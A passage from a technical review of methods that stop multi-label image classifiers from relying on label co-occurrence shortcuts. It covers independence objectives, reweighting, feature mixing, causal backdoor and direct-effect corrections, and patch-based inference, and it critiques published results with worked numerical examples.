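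The guarantee requires the true p(z₂ | z₁), which developers usually have to replace with a learned approximation. If the approximation gives every value a probability of 0.5, the "upper bound" for the faces is 0 bits. An upper bound can therefore fail, as a lower bound can, because the second network hasn't learned the dependence. *LEGO* (2025), a method for removing users' personal attributes from recommender systems, relies on the bound still holding if the joint distribution implied by the approximation is closer to the distribution of real pairs than to that of shuffled pairs. To meet this condition, the method updates the approximation before each estimate.

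*Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech* (2026) uses MINE, CLUB and a third estimator. If MINE's lower bound and CLUB's upper bound are both valid, the true mutual information lies between them, so a large gap is a useful warning that the estimate is imprecise.

### Shuffling subspaces within a group

Funke and colleagues enforce conditional independence without explicitly estimating mutual information. They use a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish original representations from shuffled ones.

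1. Encode a batch of labelled images and split each representation into one subspace per attribute.
2. Predict each attribute from its own subspace with a linear classifier, and calculate the cross-entropy loss.
3. Choose one attribute, such as glasses, and group the images by its value.
4. Within each group, keep the glasses subspaces in place and shuffle the rest of the representations among the images. All the other subspaces of an image move together.
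5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every attribute.
6. Train the discriminator to recognise the shuffled representations, given the value of the attribute that defines the group.
7. Train the encoder to lower the cross-entropy loss and to make the discriminator fail.

Suppose the encoder copies the smile into both subspaces. Of the 500 faces with glasses, 450 smile. The two subspaces match in every original representation from this group, but in only 82% of the shuffled ones. A discriminator that classifies a representation as original whenever they match is right 59% of the time on an equal mix of original and shuffled representations. The encoder can reduce this to 50% by removing the smile from the glasses subspace. If each subspace records only its own attribute, every glasses subspace in the group is the same and shuffling changes nothing.

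The version that minimises unconditional mutual information skips the grouping and shuffles each subspace across the whole batch. In both versions, a discriminator that performs at chance proves independence only if no better discriminator exists, so a weak discriminator can miss a shortcut.

### Two digits and two facial attributes

For a controlled test, Funke and colleagues placed two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset side by side, each a 3 or an 8, and covered parts of them with grey patches. In the training data, the two digits usually matched. An 8 with its left side covered can look like a 3, so the other digit becomes useful evidence, as the smile did for the blurred face.

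The experiment compared the supervised loss alone with versions that also minimise MI or CMI, at test correlations from −1 to 1. When little of the image was hidden, the supervised loss did well by itself. When more was hidden, correlation shift reduced the accuracy of the supervised and MI versions, while the CMI version was more stable. Both labels are digits, so differences between types of attribute can't explain the result.

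The second test used the CelebA attributes "Male" and "Smiling". The team selected 10,260 training images in which the two had a correlation of 0.8, so most men smiled and most women did not. The table gives the percentage of faces each version got wrong on validation images with the same correlation.

| Faces | Frequency in training | Supervised only | MI minimised | CMI minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
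| Women not smiling | Common | 4 | 24 | 9 |
| Men smiling | Common | 5 | 28 | 9 |
| Women smiling | Rare | 33 | 11 | 19 |
| Men not smiling | Rare | 49 | 26 | 25 |

Minimising CMI cut the error rate on non-smiling men from 49% to 25%, and minimising MI did almost as well. The two methods differed in the common groups, where minimising MI raised the error rate to 24% and 28%. The same thing happened in the regression with two attributes, where making the subspaces independent meant subtracting one measurement from the other. A classifier that treats a smile as evidence against "Male" would do well on smiling women and badly on smiling men.

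These error rates also predict the total error for other correlations, if the two common groups are equally large and so are the two rare ones.

| Share of faces with a rare combination | Supervised only | MI minimised | CMI minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 23% | 22% | 16% |
| 90% | 37% | 19% | 21% |

Minimising CMI gives fewer errors than the supervised loss once the rare combinations make up more than about 19% of the faces. It is the best of the three when the attributes are independent, but does not fully remove the shortcut's effects, since non-smiling men still have almost three times the error rate of smiling men.

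The encoder was also small, with three layers of 50 hidden units, and the images were 64 pixels wide. A modern pretrained network would probably extract clearer evidence from each face, leaving less for any of these objectives to correct. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that gives more weight to rare combinations, so it can't show whether CMI does better than that simpler remedy.

Funke and colleagues also reduced the number of labels to 513 for each attribute, and minimising CMI still did better under correlation shift than the other two objectives. Step 3 needs only the label of the attribute that defines the group, so an image with one missing label can still be used.

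### From two attributes to many

The method requires discrete attributes, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of attributes and the number of values each can take, while the MI version needs a constant amount. With COCO's 80 labels, the method would have to group and shuffle each batch for 160 label values.

Rare labels cause a further problem. About 2.7% of COCO-Stuff's training images show skis, so a batch of 100 has two or three such images. Skis without a person appear in about one image in 2,850, or once every 29 batches. In most batches, the discriminator therefore could not detect a subspace that responds to skis only when a person is also present. Using larger batches or deliberately sampling rare combinations would help, but sampling for one pair of labels changes the frequencies of others.

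Funke and colleagues reported results for up to ten attributes on artificial data, where each measurement was an attribute plus noise. But for the CMI version, they used the known best solution instead of training a model to find it, and checked that a discriminator could not beat chance on it. This supports the objective but does not show that adversarial training would find the solution with ten attributes.

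A developer must also decide in advance which correlations to discard. The algorithm treats every correlation among the chosen attributes as unreliable.

### Reweighting before requiring independence

Independent subspaces conflict with accurate prediction because the attributes are correlated. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, remove that correlation first. If y is the label to predict and v is the attribute that could serve as a shortcut, each training image gets the weight

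u(y, v) = P(y)P(v) / P(y, v)

Among the 1,000 faces, those with both a smile and glasses, or with neither, get a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56, and those with only one get 0.25/0.05 = 5. The weighted data have 250 faces in each of the four groups, so the attributes are independent and the proposition about lost information no longer applies.

The weights make training less stable because a few images have large weights. An average over these weighted faces is about as precise as one over 360 equally weighted faces. Makar and colleagues therefore penalize the maximum mean discrepancy between the weighted representations of images with v and those of images without v. This discrepancy is a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are the same. They also discard any trained model whose penalty on validation images is significantly above zero, and choose the most accurate of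 the rest.

They tested this on CheXpert scans with a version of Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. In training, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men had no findings. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Same correlation as in training | Sex and pneumonia independent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
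| Conditional penalty, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Combining the weights with the penalty gave the best result after the shift and lost almost nothing before it. The penalty without weights had a much lower AUC before the shift, as expected from the proposition. The standard classifier's scores are harder to interpret because it did worse than the weighted ones even at the training correlation, where relying on sex should have helped, and its standard errors were above 0.06. The gain of 0.06 from adding the penalty to the weights is more reliable, since the standard errors for those two versions were 0.006 and 0.019 after the shift.

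The conditional penalty compares men with women separately among patients with and without pneumonia. Like CMI, it is compatible with accurate prediction, but it did worse than the weighted penalty. Makar and colleagues suspect that splitting each batch by diagnosis leaves too few scans for a stable estimate. Funke and colleagues' algorithm also splits its batches, so it may have the same weakness.

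The weighted method treats one binary attribute as the shortcut and does not need to predict it. A multi-label classifier must predict every label, and each label is also a possible shortcut for the others. Making all 80 COCO labels independent at once would require a weight for every combination, and most combinations never occur. Weighting one pair at a time avoids this, but gives the same image a different weight for each pair.

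### Mixing features from different pedestrians

Zhou and colleagues developed a cheaper method for pedestrian attributes. Their network computes one component fₛ for each attribute s and adds the components to get the features for the whole image. Their stated aim is

I(yₖ; fₛ) = 0 for every two different attributes k and s

where yₖ is the label of attribute k. This is the mutual information between one attribute's label and another attribute's features, whereas the impossibility proposition concerns two subspaces. The same conflict arises, however, because a component that identifies smiles perfectly also carries information about glasses. The stated aim is therefore impossible for correlated attributes unless a component loses information about its own attribute.

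The training loss imposes a weaker condition than this, requiring only that the prediction of one attribute not change when another attribute's component does. The condition is weaker because Zhou and colleagues derive the loss by averaging over the other components as if their distribution did not depend on fₛ. A network can meet this weaker condition and still be accurate, so the proposition does not apply to the loss.

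Training needs no estimator or discriminator:

1. Compute the components for a training image.
2. For each attribute, choose another training image at random and mix the two components with a random weight α.
3. Mix the two labels for that attribute in the same proportion. A component that is 70% from a person with a hat and 30% from a person without one gets a target of 0.7 for "hat".
4. Add the mixed components and train the network to predict the mixed labels.

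Each attribute has its own partner image and its own α, so the mixed labels no longer follow the original co-occurrence. When the two labels are the same, the method mixes the length and direction of the components separately, which produces more varied examples. A slower version, which needs a separate prediction for every attribute, keeps one component unchanged, mixes the others, and requires the correct answer for the unchanged component's attribute.

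Mixing prevents the final classifier from using the smile component to predict glasses, but the network can still compute the glasses component from the mouth. That component would match the glasses label on 90% of the training faces, and just as often after mixing, because each label moves with its component. The loss therefore still rewards this shortcut inside the encoder.

The next table gives results on the two splits in which nobody appears in both training and test images. The F1 score combines precision and recall for each image's list of attributes.

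| Network | RAPzs, mean accuracy | RAPzs, F1 | PETAzs, mean accuracy | PETAzs, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | 72.3 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-50, mixed components | 76.7 | 77.9 | 74.4 | 72.4 |
| ConvNeXt, plain | 76.5 | 80.3 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| ConvNeXt, mixed components | 80.2 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 75.9 |

With extra data augmentation, the ResNet-50 version reached a mean accuracy of 77.5% on RAPzs and 75.1% on PETAzs. JLAC, which models relations between attributes, reached 76.4% and 73.6%. Discarding those relations therefore did not hurt attribute recognition on new people.

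The cause of the gain is less clear. On the original PETA split, where memorised correlations should help, the method still gained 2.0 points, compared with 2.7 on PETAzs. Mean accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 points on the new splits, but F1 rose by only about 0.1 to 1.2. On PA100K, the largest gains were for attributes that are very rare or very common. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to weaker co-occurrence bias, but marking rare attributes as present more often can also raise mean accuracy. A threshold-free measure such as AUC would help distinguish these explanations.

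They ran their ablations only on PA100K, so none of them use the PETAzs or RAPzs splits.

| Training on PA100K | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 80.4 |
| MixUp, which mixes whole images and their labels | 79.7 |
| Slower version | 83.2 |
| Slower version, length and direction mixed separately | 83.8 |
| Faster version | 83.8 |
| Faster version, length and direction mixed separately | 84.5 |

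MixUp lowered the score, so ordinary image mixing does not explain the gain. The experiments lack a network with separate components and no mixing, which would show how much the extra layer contributes. Zhou and colleagues also found that the method weakened the label correlation pattern in the last layer's weights. This fits what the loss can achieve in the final classifier, but it doesn't show which pixels each component uses.

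### Restricting a subspace to its own label

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, set a stricter requirement. For each attribute cⱼ, they minimise

I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ)

Given its attribute, a subspace should contain no further information about the image x. If this holds exactly, the subspace is also independent of the other subspaces given its attribute. For a yes-or-no attribute, the penalty is the sum of squared distances between the subspace and a target, which is 3 if the attribute is present and −3 if it is absent. This requires no discriminator or grouping, so it is easy to apply to many labels.

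The penalty removes co-occurrence evidence only if the image clearly shows whether the attribute is present. If the probability of an attribute given the image is p, the value that minimises the expected squared distance is 3(2p − 1). For the blurred smiling face, where the smile raised the probability of glasses from 0.17 to 0.64, that value rises from −2 to 0.86. The penalty, like cross-entropy, is therefore lower on average when the classifier uses the smile. It discourages information that does not help predict the label, which is a different problem from a co-occurrence shortcut.

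Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on two sets of synthetic images and three sets of photographs. They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about unlisted attributes that the representation removes, beyond what the listed attributes explain. Each pair of percentages compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with theirs at the strongest penalty.

| Images | Leakage | Accuracy on listed attributes | Accuracy on the final task |
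|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, synthetic | 28.1 → 0.0 | 100 → 100 | 99.9 → 24.9 |
| Shapes3D, synthetic | 18.1 → 0.0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 18.5 → 17.6 | 84.8 → 84.8 | 73.8 → 70.5 |
| CUB birds | 3.8 → 2.4 | 96.3 → 95.8 | 77.6 → 73.5 |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 1.4 → 0.7 | 98.1 → 97.6 | 91.1 → 88.7 |

The penalty removed all the measured leakage from the synthetic images, but final-task accuracy collapsed because the listed attributes carry little information about the answer. On photographs the penalty had a much smaller effect, and on CIFAR-10, with 64 listed attributes, most of the leakage remained. The photographs have many labels, but the main experiments do not change how often those labels appear together, so they do not test correlation shift.

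### Learning the attributes without labels

Other methods are designed to separate attributes without labels for them. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* tested variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Training also encourages the numbers to be independent. The paper proves that when the true attributes are correlated, a model with independent numbers can match the data perfectly only if it mixes the attributes.

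One test on synthetic scenes correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. An entanglement score measured how hard it was to separate two attributes in the representation. For size and angle, the score was 0.38 at the strongest correlation and fell to 0.26 and then 0.13 as the correlation weakened, while the median for uncorrelated pairs was 0.09. The effect was smaller in two other datasets, with scores of 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16. In the models the researchers inspected, one number in the representation typically tracked the direction in which size and angle rose together, and another tracked deviations from it. These resemble the sum and difference in the regression example.

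The information about each attribute was still there. After training, the researchers used 100 labelled images to fit a linear correction, which lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labelled images lowered it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differ in one attribute often separated the attributes perfectly, even when every pair followed the correlation. Multi-label datasets have far more than 100 labelled images, but they rarely contain such pairs. Video frames or edited images might supply them.

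Roth and colleagues turned their weaker requirement, that any two values can occur together, into a penalty. For each pair of numbers in the representation:

1. Collect the values that each number takes in a batch.
2. Form every possible combination of those values.
3. Find the distance from each combination to the nearest one that actually occurs in the batch.
4. Take the largest of these distances, and add it to the results for the other pairs.

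Suppose a batch contains the combinations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The missing combination, (0, 1), is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbours. Adding one image at (0.1, 0.9) reduces the penalty to 0.14. A reconstruction loss prevents the network from giving every image the same representation, which would lower the distances.

The next table gives the median disentanglement score on Shapes3D for a standard autoencoder with and without the penalty. The score is 100 when each number helps to predict only one attribute. All models were tested on uncorrelated images.

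| Training correlations | Standard | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair of attributes | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One attribute correlated with all the others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

The penalty helped in every row, but disentanglement remained poor with three correlated pairs. In that setting, the scores on two other synthetic collections rose only from 11.4 to 15.8 and from 11.8 to 16.1. Roth and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the attributes from the Shapes3D representations, and the penalty improved the classifiers' accuracy most when the correlation changed most.

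Rare combinations would be a problem for this penalty too. Most batches of 100 COCO images contain no image of skis without a person, so even a correct representation would get a high penalty for that combination. The network could lower the penalty by making its representation of skis less distinct, which would make them harder to recognise.

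## Co-occurrence as confounder or mediator

The methods described so far mostly treat every correlation between the chosen attributes as unreliable. Causal methods instead use an assumption about why labels occur together to separate helpful from misleading context. If the scene influences both which objects are in the image and what the classifier predicts, it is a confounder, or common cause. If companion objects influence the prediction through features that combine several objects, those features are a mediator. The same training statistics can fit either description, but the corrections differ. The classifier corrects for a confounder by averaging over possible contexts, and for a mediator by subtracting the part of the prediction that the companion objects produce on their own.

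### Averaging over contexts

Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs show a beach. People appear in 180 of the beach pictures and 320 of the others. Surfboards appear in half of the beach pictures, whether or not anyone is there, and in none of the others. Surfboards are then in 18% of the pictures with a person (90 of 500) but only 10% of all pictures. A person is evidence for a surfboard only because people are more common in beach pictures.

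Backdoor adjustment removes this indirect link:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, C = c) P(C = c)

The sum runs over the values c of the confounder C, and do(X) means that someone sets X instead of observing it. Here X is "person", Y is "surfboard" and C is the scene. The formula weights each scene by its overall frequency instead of its frequency among pictures of people. This gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0, or 10%, so the person no longer makes a surfboard more likely.

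The same quantity has a second form, called inverse probability weighting:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(X, Y, C = c) / P(X | C = c)

People appear in 90% of the beach pictures, so each of the 90 pictures with a person and a surfboard gets a weight of 1/0.9. Together they count as 100 pictures out of 1,000, which is again 10%.

Both forms require a list of confounders, which nobody can write for ordinary photographs. Zhu and colleagues describe the set as unobservable and potentially infinite. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (2020) points out that a photograph doesn't record why its objects are together. If keyboards and mice often appear with tables, a model may link them to the table instead of the computer they belong to. The paper's method used other objects as the confounders. Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *In Pursuit of Causal Label Correlations for Multi-label Image Recognition* (2024), object that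 when a person appears with a surfboard, the real confounder is the beach, which may have no label. Textures can also be confounders.

### Three approximations

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called CCD in *Contextual Debiasing for Visual Recognition With Causal Mechanisms*. According to Zhu and colleagues, it starts from inverse probability weighting, which avoids estimating P(C), and then approximates the adjusted prediction by sampling scores from several parallel parts of the classifier.

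Interventional Dual Attention (IDA), from 2023, applies a similar idea to attention, the learned weights that decide how much each part of an image contributes. *Causality Compensated Attention for Contextual Biased Visual Recognition* argues that attention often highlights the target along with objects that usually appear with it. IDA uses two attention layers and repeated sampling to compensate for this. In both CCD and IDA, X is the object's features and Y is the prediction.

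Chen and colleagues instead use X and Y for two labels, and build an explicit set of stand-in confounders:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and collect its features at every location in every training image.
2. Sort these features into 80 clusters. The centre of each cluster stands for one confounder c, and the data supply its frequency P(c).
3. For a new image, use a transformer to extract one set of features per label, and predict each label from these features.
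4. Make a second prediction by adding each cluster centre to the label features, computing a score for every label, and averaging the scores with the weights P(c).
5. Average the two predictions.

Step 4 averages scores and then applies the sigmoid function, while the formula averages probabilities. The results can differ greatly. Suppose the probability of a surfboard is 0.5 on a beach and 0.001 elsewhere, and 20% of pictures show a beach. Averaging the probabilities gives 10%. Averaging the corresponding scores, 0 and −6.9, and then applying the sigmoid gives 0.4%.

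Training also fits the final predictions to the labels with a standard loss. No term in that loss penalizes a mismatch between the score for a given cluster and how often the label appears in that context. On the training images, the loss is lowest when the output equals the ordinary probability of the label given the image, not the adjusted probability. The formula therefore motivates the design but does not guarantee that the network computes P(Y | do(X)).

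Chen and colleagues call a correlation causal if P(Y | do(X)) is greater than P(Y). By their network's estimates, the presence of a person raises the probability of clothes and skis and lowers that of a cat. The network therefore keeps the link from people to skis, which is one of the biased pairs that Singh and colleagues set out to weaken.

### Scores when co-occurrence changes

The next table gives the mAP scores that Chen and colleagues report. The first column of scores is for ordinary COCO test images. The last two columns are for classifiers trained on one collection and tested on another, using the 14 labels that COCO shares with NUS-WIDE, a large photo collection. Neither ML-GCN, which uses a co-occurrence table, nor Q2L, which uses a transformer to extract features for each label, has a causal correction.

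| Method | COCO, ordinary | COCO-Stuff, exclusive | COCO-Stuff, co-occurring | COCO to NUS-WIDE | NUS-WIDE to COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 79.1 | 21.9 | 65.5 | 81.1 | 77.1 |
| ML-GCN | 83.0 | 18.6 | 67.1 | 81.4 | 77.2 |
| Q2L | 84.9 | 23.5 | 67.1 | 82.1 | 78.6 |
| CCD | 84.0 | 23.8 | 65.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| IDA | 84.8 | 25.2 | 64.9 | 82.3 | 78.9 |
| Stand-in confounders | 84.9 | 29.7 | 69.6 | 83.2 | 80.2 |

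Scores on ordinary images do not predict performance on exclusive images. ML-GCN gained 3.9 points over the plain network on ordinary COCO images and lost 3.3 on exclusive ones, as we would expect from a method that builds in the training co-occurrence. Q2L and the stand-in confounders tie on ordinary images but differ by 6.2 points on exclusive ones.

The evidence that CCD and IDA correct co-occurrence shortcuts is weak. They improved the exclusive score by 1.9 and 3.3 points, but Q2L, which has no causal correction, improved it by 1.6. CCD did slightly worse than Q2L in both tests on a new collection. On DeepFashion's exclusive images, CCD matched the plain network's top-3 recall of 11.5 and IDA scored 11.3, while the stand-in confounders reached 14.6.

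The 7.8-point gain from the stand-in confounders is larger than the 4.3 points that Singh and colleagues gained with feature splitting, and performance on co-occurring images also improved. But the result comes from a single run with a fixed random seed, and the exclusive sets for some labels contain only about ten images. The gain across collections was 2.1 to 3.1 points, but the two collections also differ in their photographs and labelling practices, so these tests don't isolate co-occurrence.

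As a control, Chen and colleagues repeated the COCO-Stuff test with other vectors in place of the cluster centres. The results make it less likely that the extra layers alone explain the gain.

| Stand-in for the confounders | Exclusive | Co-occurring |
|---|---|---|
| None (step 3 only) | 22.1 | 67.0 |
| Random vectors | 22.1 | 66.3 |
| Features from early in training | 27.8 | 69.1 |
| The label features themselves | 28.0 | 69.3 |
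| Cluster centres | 29.7 | 69.6 |

Extracting separate features for each label added only 0.2 points on exclusive images (first row), although it should help the network find small objects. Random vectors didn't help either, so the content of the stand-ins matters. But the label features did almost as well as the cluster centres, even though they describe the labelled objects and aren't meant to represent unlabelled scenes. This weakens the case that the method works by averaging over hidden contexts.

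Using a stronger pretrained network helped more than any of these corrections. Replacing ResNet-50 with BEiT-3 Large, a much larger model pretrained on images and text, raised the plain exclusive score from 21.9 to 46.8. Adding the stand-in confounders raised it further to 56.6, so the method still helps when the features are good.

### Subtracting what the companion predicts

Xie and colleagues treat co-occurrence as a mediator. In their causal graph, the target object X affects the prediction Y both directly and through O, the combined features that X and its companion Z produce. These features help when the target is hard to see and mislead when it is absent. They intend the graph to explain why their shared network had both more true positives and more false positives than separate networks.

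Their correction is the total direct effect (TDE). For label k in image i,

TDEₖ(i) = P(Yₒ = 1 | X = x, Z = z) − P(Yₒ = 1 | X = x₀, Z = z)

Here x₀ means the target is masked, and the subscript o means the combined features keep their influence in both terms. The first term is the prediction for the whole image, and the second is what the classifier would predict from the companion alone. If a classifier gives skis a probability of 0.7 whether or not they are in the picture, the TDE is zero.

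For the blurred smiling face from earlier, the classifier outputs 0.64. With the eyes covered, only the smile's odds of 9 to 1 remain, and the classifier outputs 0.90. The TDE is 0.64 − 0.90 = −0.26, which cannot be a probability. Xie and colleagues mention negative values as one reason to look for another form.

Subtracting the scores before the sigmoid avoids this problem. A score is the logarithm of the odds, so the subtraction divides the odds by 9. This corrects for outdated statistics in the same way as replacing the training odds by hand, and it gives the same probability, 0.17. Neither method can repair over-reliance.

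The subtraction requires an image with the target masked, but multi-label annotations don't give the target's location. CCD, which combines a TDE with its backdoor adjustment, therefore builds a substitute for the second term. Zhu and colleagues explain that CCD averages each label's features early in training, then mixes these averages according to the image's label probabilities.

### Replacing subtraction with addition

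Xie and colleagues choose a different route. They replace the subtraction with a sum that they call equivalent:

TDEₖ(i) = P(Yₒ = 1 | X = x, Z = z) + λ P(Yₒ = 1 | X = x, Z = z₀)

Here z₀ means that the companion is masked, and λ is a number that depends on the dataset. Instead of removing what the companion predicts alone, the new form adds what the target predicts alone. The paper's appendix derives it from this equation:

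P(Y | x₀, z) P(x₀, z) = P(Y | x, z) P(x, z) − P(Y | x, z₀) P(x, z₀)

The appendix justifies the equation by the law of total probability, on the grounds that the three cases (both objects, target only, companion only) are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. But the three cases leave out images with neither object. Even if they did cover everything, the law would imply that the three products add up to P(Y), not that one of them equals the difference between the other two.

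A perfect classifier violates the equation. Suppose glasses are the target and smiles the companion, and that 45% of the 1,000 faces have both, 5% have only glasses and 5% have only a smile. A perfect classifier never predicts glasses on a face that has only a smile, so the left side is 0, but the right side is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40.

Xie and colleagues set λ to 1 because it worked well in their experiments, but the derivation doesn't lead to that value either. With α = P(x, z)/P(x₀, z) and β = P(x, z₀)/P(x₀, z), it gives λ = β/(1 − α). For the faces, α is 9 and β is 1, so λ is −1/8. The appendix also drops a factor of 1 − α as harmless, but here that factor is −8, and dropping it reverses the ranking of the images. If the equation held for a classifier that always answers "present", α would equal 1 + β and λ would be −1.

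The two forms can also give different results. The next table shows both applied to the scores for a smiling face with λ = 1, assuming that the classifier has learned the training odds correctly and that covering part of the face removes only that part's evidence.

| Evidence against glasses | Whole face | Subtraction | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
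| 100 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Subtraction removes the factor of 9 from the smile. Addition keeps it and counts the evidence from the eyes twice, so the smile outweighs that evidence when it is weaker than 3 to 1, instead of 9 to 1. Addition therefore weakens the shortcut without removing it, and is not in general equivalent to the TDE.

### Predicting from patches

To estimate the prediction without companions, Xie and colleagues divide the image into patches. Patch-based inference works with a classifier that has already been trained:

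1. Cut the image into four equal patches and enlarge each one to the size of the whole image.
2. Run the classifier on the image and on each patch. For a given label, this produces an image score p and patch scores q₁ to q₄.
3. Give each patch the weight wⱼ = exp(qⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(qₗ/τ), where a smaller τ gives more weight to the highest-scoring patch.
4. Compute the weighted average q of the patch scores.
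5. Output σ(p + λq), with λ = 1.

If the patch scores for "skis" are 2, −2, −2 and −2 and τ is 1, the first patch gets 95% of the weight and q is 1.79.

The highest-scoring patch need not contain the target. If a classifier infers skis from people, the patch with the person may score highest even when the image has no skis. A co-occurring object that touches the target, such as a skier, will often be in the same patch, so the method separates objects best when they are far apart.

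A classifier trained only on whole images may also be less certain about patches. Patch-based training addresses this by training on both. The network uses the same feature layers for both but has separate output layers for the image scores, patch scores and patch weights. The loss adds a term for the image prediction to a term for the combined patch prediction, and both use a variant of binary cross-entropy that gives positive labels more influence. The labels still describe the whole image, so the network can lower its loss by predicting "skis" from a patch that shows only a person.

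On ordinary COCO images, patch-based inference raised TResNet-L's mAP from 86.6 to 87.6 without retraining, and patch-based training raised it to 88.7. On 256 Visual Genome labels, a version with more pretraining improved from 53.9 to 54.8 with patch-based inference and to 56.2 with patch-based training. On Pascal VOC, which has only 1.5 labels per image, patch-based training added 0.4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that weaker co-occurrence may explain the smaller gain, but the starting score of 95.8 also left little room for improvement.

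They did not test the method on images where co-occurrence had changed. Their closest evidence comes from pairs of COCO labels with a co-occurrence probability above 0.2. Patch-based training lowered the conditional false positive rate for about 76% of these pairs and raised the conditional true positive rate for about 77%. A weaker shortcut would lower the false positive rate, but so would a better view of small objects, which would also explain the higher true positive rate.

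### Image size and averaging

Enlarging a patch doubles the width of every object in it, and larger images are known to improve accuracy. In *Modeling Label Correlations with Latent Context for Multi-Label Recognition*, Chen, Cui and colleagues report that moving from 448 to 576 pixels raised mAP on COCO from 84.0 to 85.3 for CCD, from 84.8 to 86.3 for IDA and from 84.9 to 86.5 for Q2L. Each gain was larger than the difference between any two of these methods at the same image size. Their own method, which deliberately uses context, scored 86.8 at 448 pixels, higher than all three, so a classifier does not need to discard context to score well on ordinary test images.

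To control for object size, Xie and colleagues trained networks on enlarged patches alone. They cut the patches from images already reduced to 448 pixels, so enlarging them added no detail. The last three rows use Q2L with different pretraining data.

| Network | Whole image | Enlarged patches only | Image and patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| TResNet-L | 86.6 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Q2L, ImageNet | 87.3 | 87.9 | 89.5 |
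| Q2L, ImageNet-21k | 89.2 | 89.1 | 91.0 |
| Q2L, Open Images | 90.1 | 90.1 | 91.7 |

The patches alone added at most 0.6 points, while the combination added 1.6 to 2.2 points. Object size by itself therefore explains little of the gain. Xie and colleagues conclude that the rest comes from separating co-occurring objects.

Averaging is another possible explanation, because two predictors with similar accuracy and different errors usually do better together than alone, whether or not their errors involve co-occurrence. Xie and colleagues also found that the image scores were better for some labels and the patch scores for others, and that their sum beat the better of the two for almost every label. We would expect this from averaging too, since the whole image preserves large objects and context, while the patches show small objects in more detail.

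One useful control would be to add the scores of two networks trained separately on whole images. Another would be to combine the image with enlarged crops that always contain both the target and its companion. If these did as well on ordinary images, the gain would not depend on masking companions. A test on exclusive images would show more directly whether the shortcut had weakened.

### An assumed causal graph

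The main objection to all these methods is that their designers assume the causal graph instead of learning it from the data. In the beach pictures, if the beach influences whether people are present, the adjusted probability of a surfboard given a person is 10%. But if people influence the scene, because photographers take their friends to the beach, then the beach is a mediator and the adjusted probability is the original 18%. The same 1,000 pictures fit both graphs, so label counts cannot determine which correction is right.

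A wrong graph can also remove useful evidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, describe training a model to recognize dogs separately on grass and on roads, so that it cannot rely on either background to identify a dog. They warn that adjusting for poorly chosen contexts can discard real features of an object, such as a bird's wing.

Chen and colleagues can best defend their correction with their experiments. It improved results on exclusive images and on a new collection, and it failed when random vectors replaced the stand-in confounders. A correction can be useful even if its causal graph is only roughly right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say exactly what each cluster represents, and that the clusters depend on the training collection. Xie and colleagues can reply that their graph explains why both true and false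 positives rise under shared training, although other explanations also fit that result.

Newer methods represent context differently, but most still assume the causal graph. Li, Mao and colleagues, in *Prototype-based Causal Intervention for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026), criticise fixed sets of confounders because they cannot adapt as the network's features change during training. Their method approximates backdoor adjustment with prototypes and needs only image-level labels. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) returns to subtraction, estimating the background's effect within the model's internal representation and removing it without further training.

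Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Invariance and Counterfactual Learning Driven Cooperative Game for Multi-Label Classification*, do try to learn a causal graph between labels, for text instead of images. But training pulls the weight of each link towards

γ × (co-occurrence of the two labels) + (1 − γ) × (similarity of their meanings)

where γ sets the balance between the two. Both quantities are the same in either direction, so this target cannot distinguish a cause from an effect. It also builds the training co-occurrence into the graph that is supposed to correct it. One of the learned links runs from "Humans" to "Risk Factors", which is hard to interpret as a cause.

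Fan and colleagues also tested their method under a real shift, training on earlier Reuters news articles and testing on later ones. Its mAP fell by 4.2 points, from 89.1 to 84.9, while the mAP of RoBERTa, a standard language model, fell by 13.1. Much of this robustness seems to come from a separate loss term that keeps the features stable when synonyms or sentence structure change, since performance dropped sharply without it. Removing the causal graph lowered mAP by 1.6 points on another dataset, but that test involved no shift. Topics and wording also change over time, so the news experiment does not show how well the graph handles a change in label co-occurrence.

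## When one label should inform another

Training a classifier to ignore co-occurrence can increase its errors on common combinations of labels. In the CelebA test of Funke and colleagues, minimising conditional mutual information roughly doubled those errors, though it reduced errors on rare combinations. Letting one label inform another is justified if some images leave a label in doubt, the other labels help to settle that doubt, and labels co-occur in use as they did in training.

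### Ambiguous images

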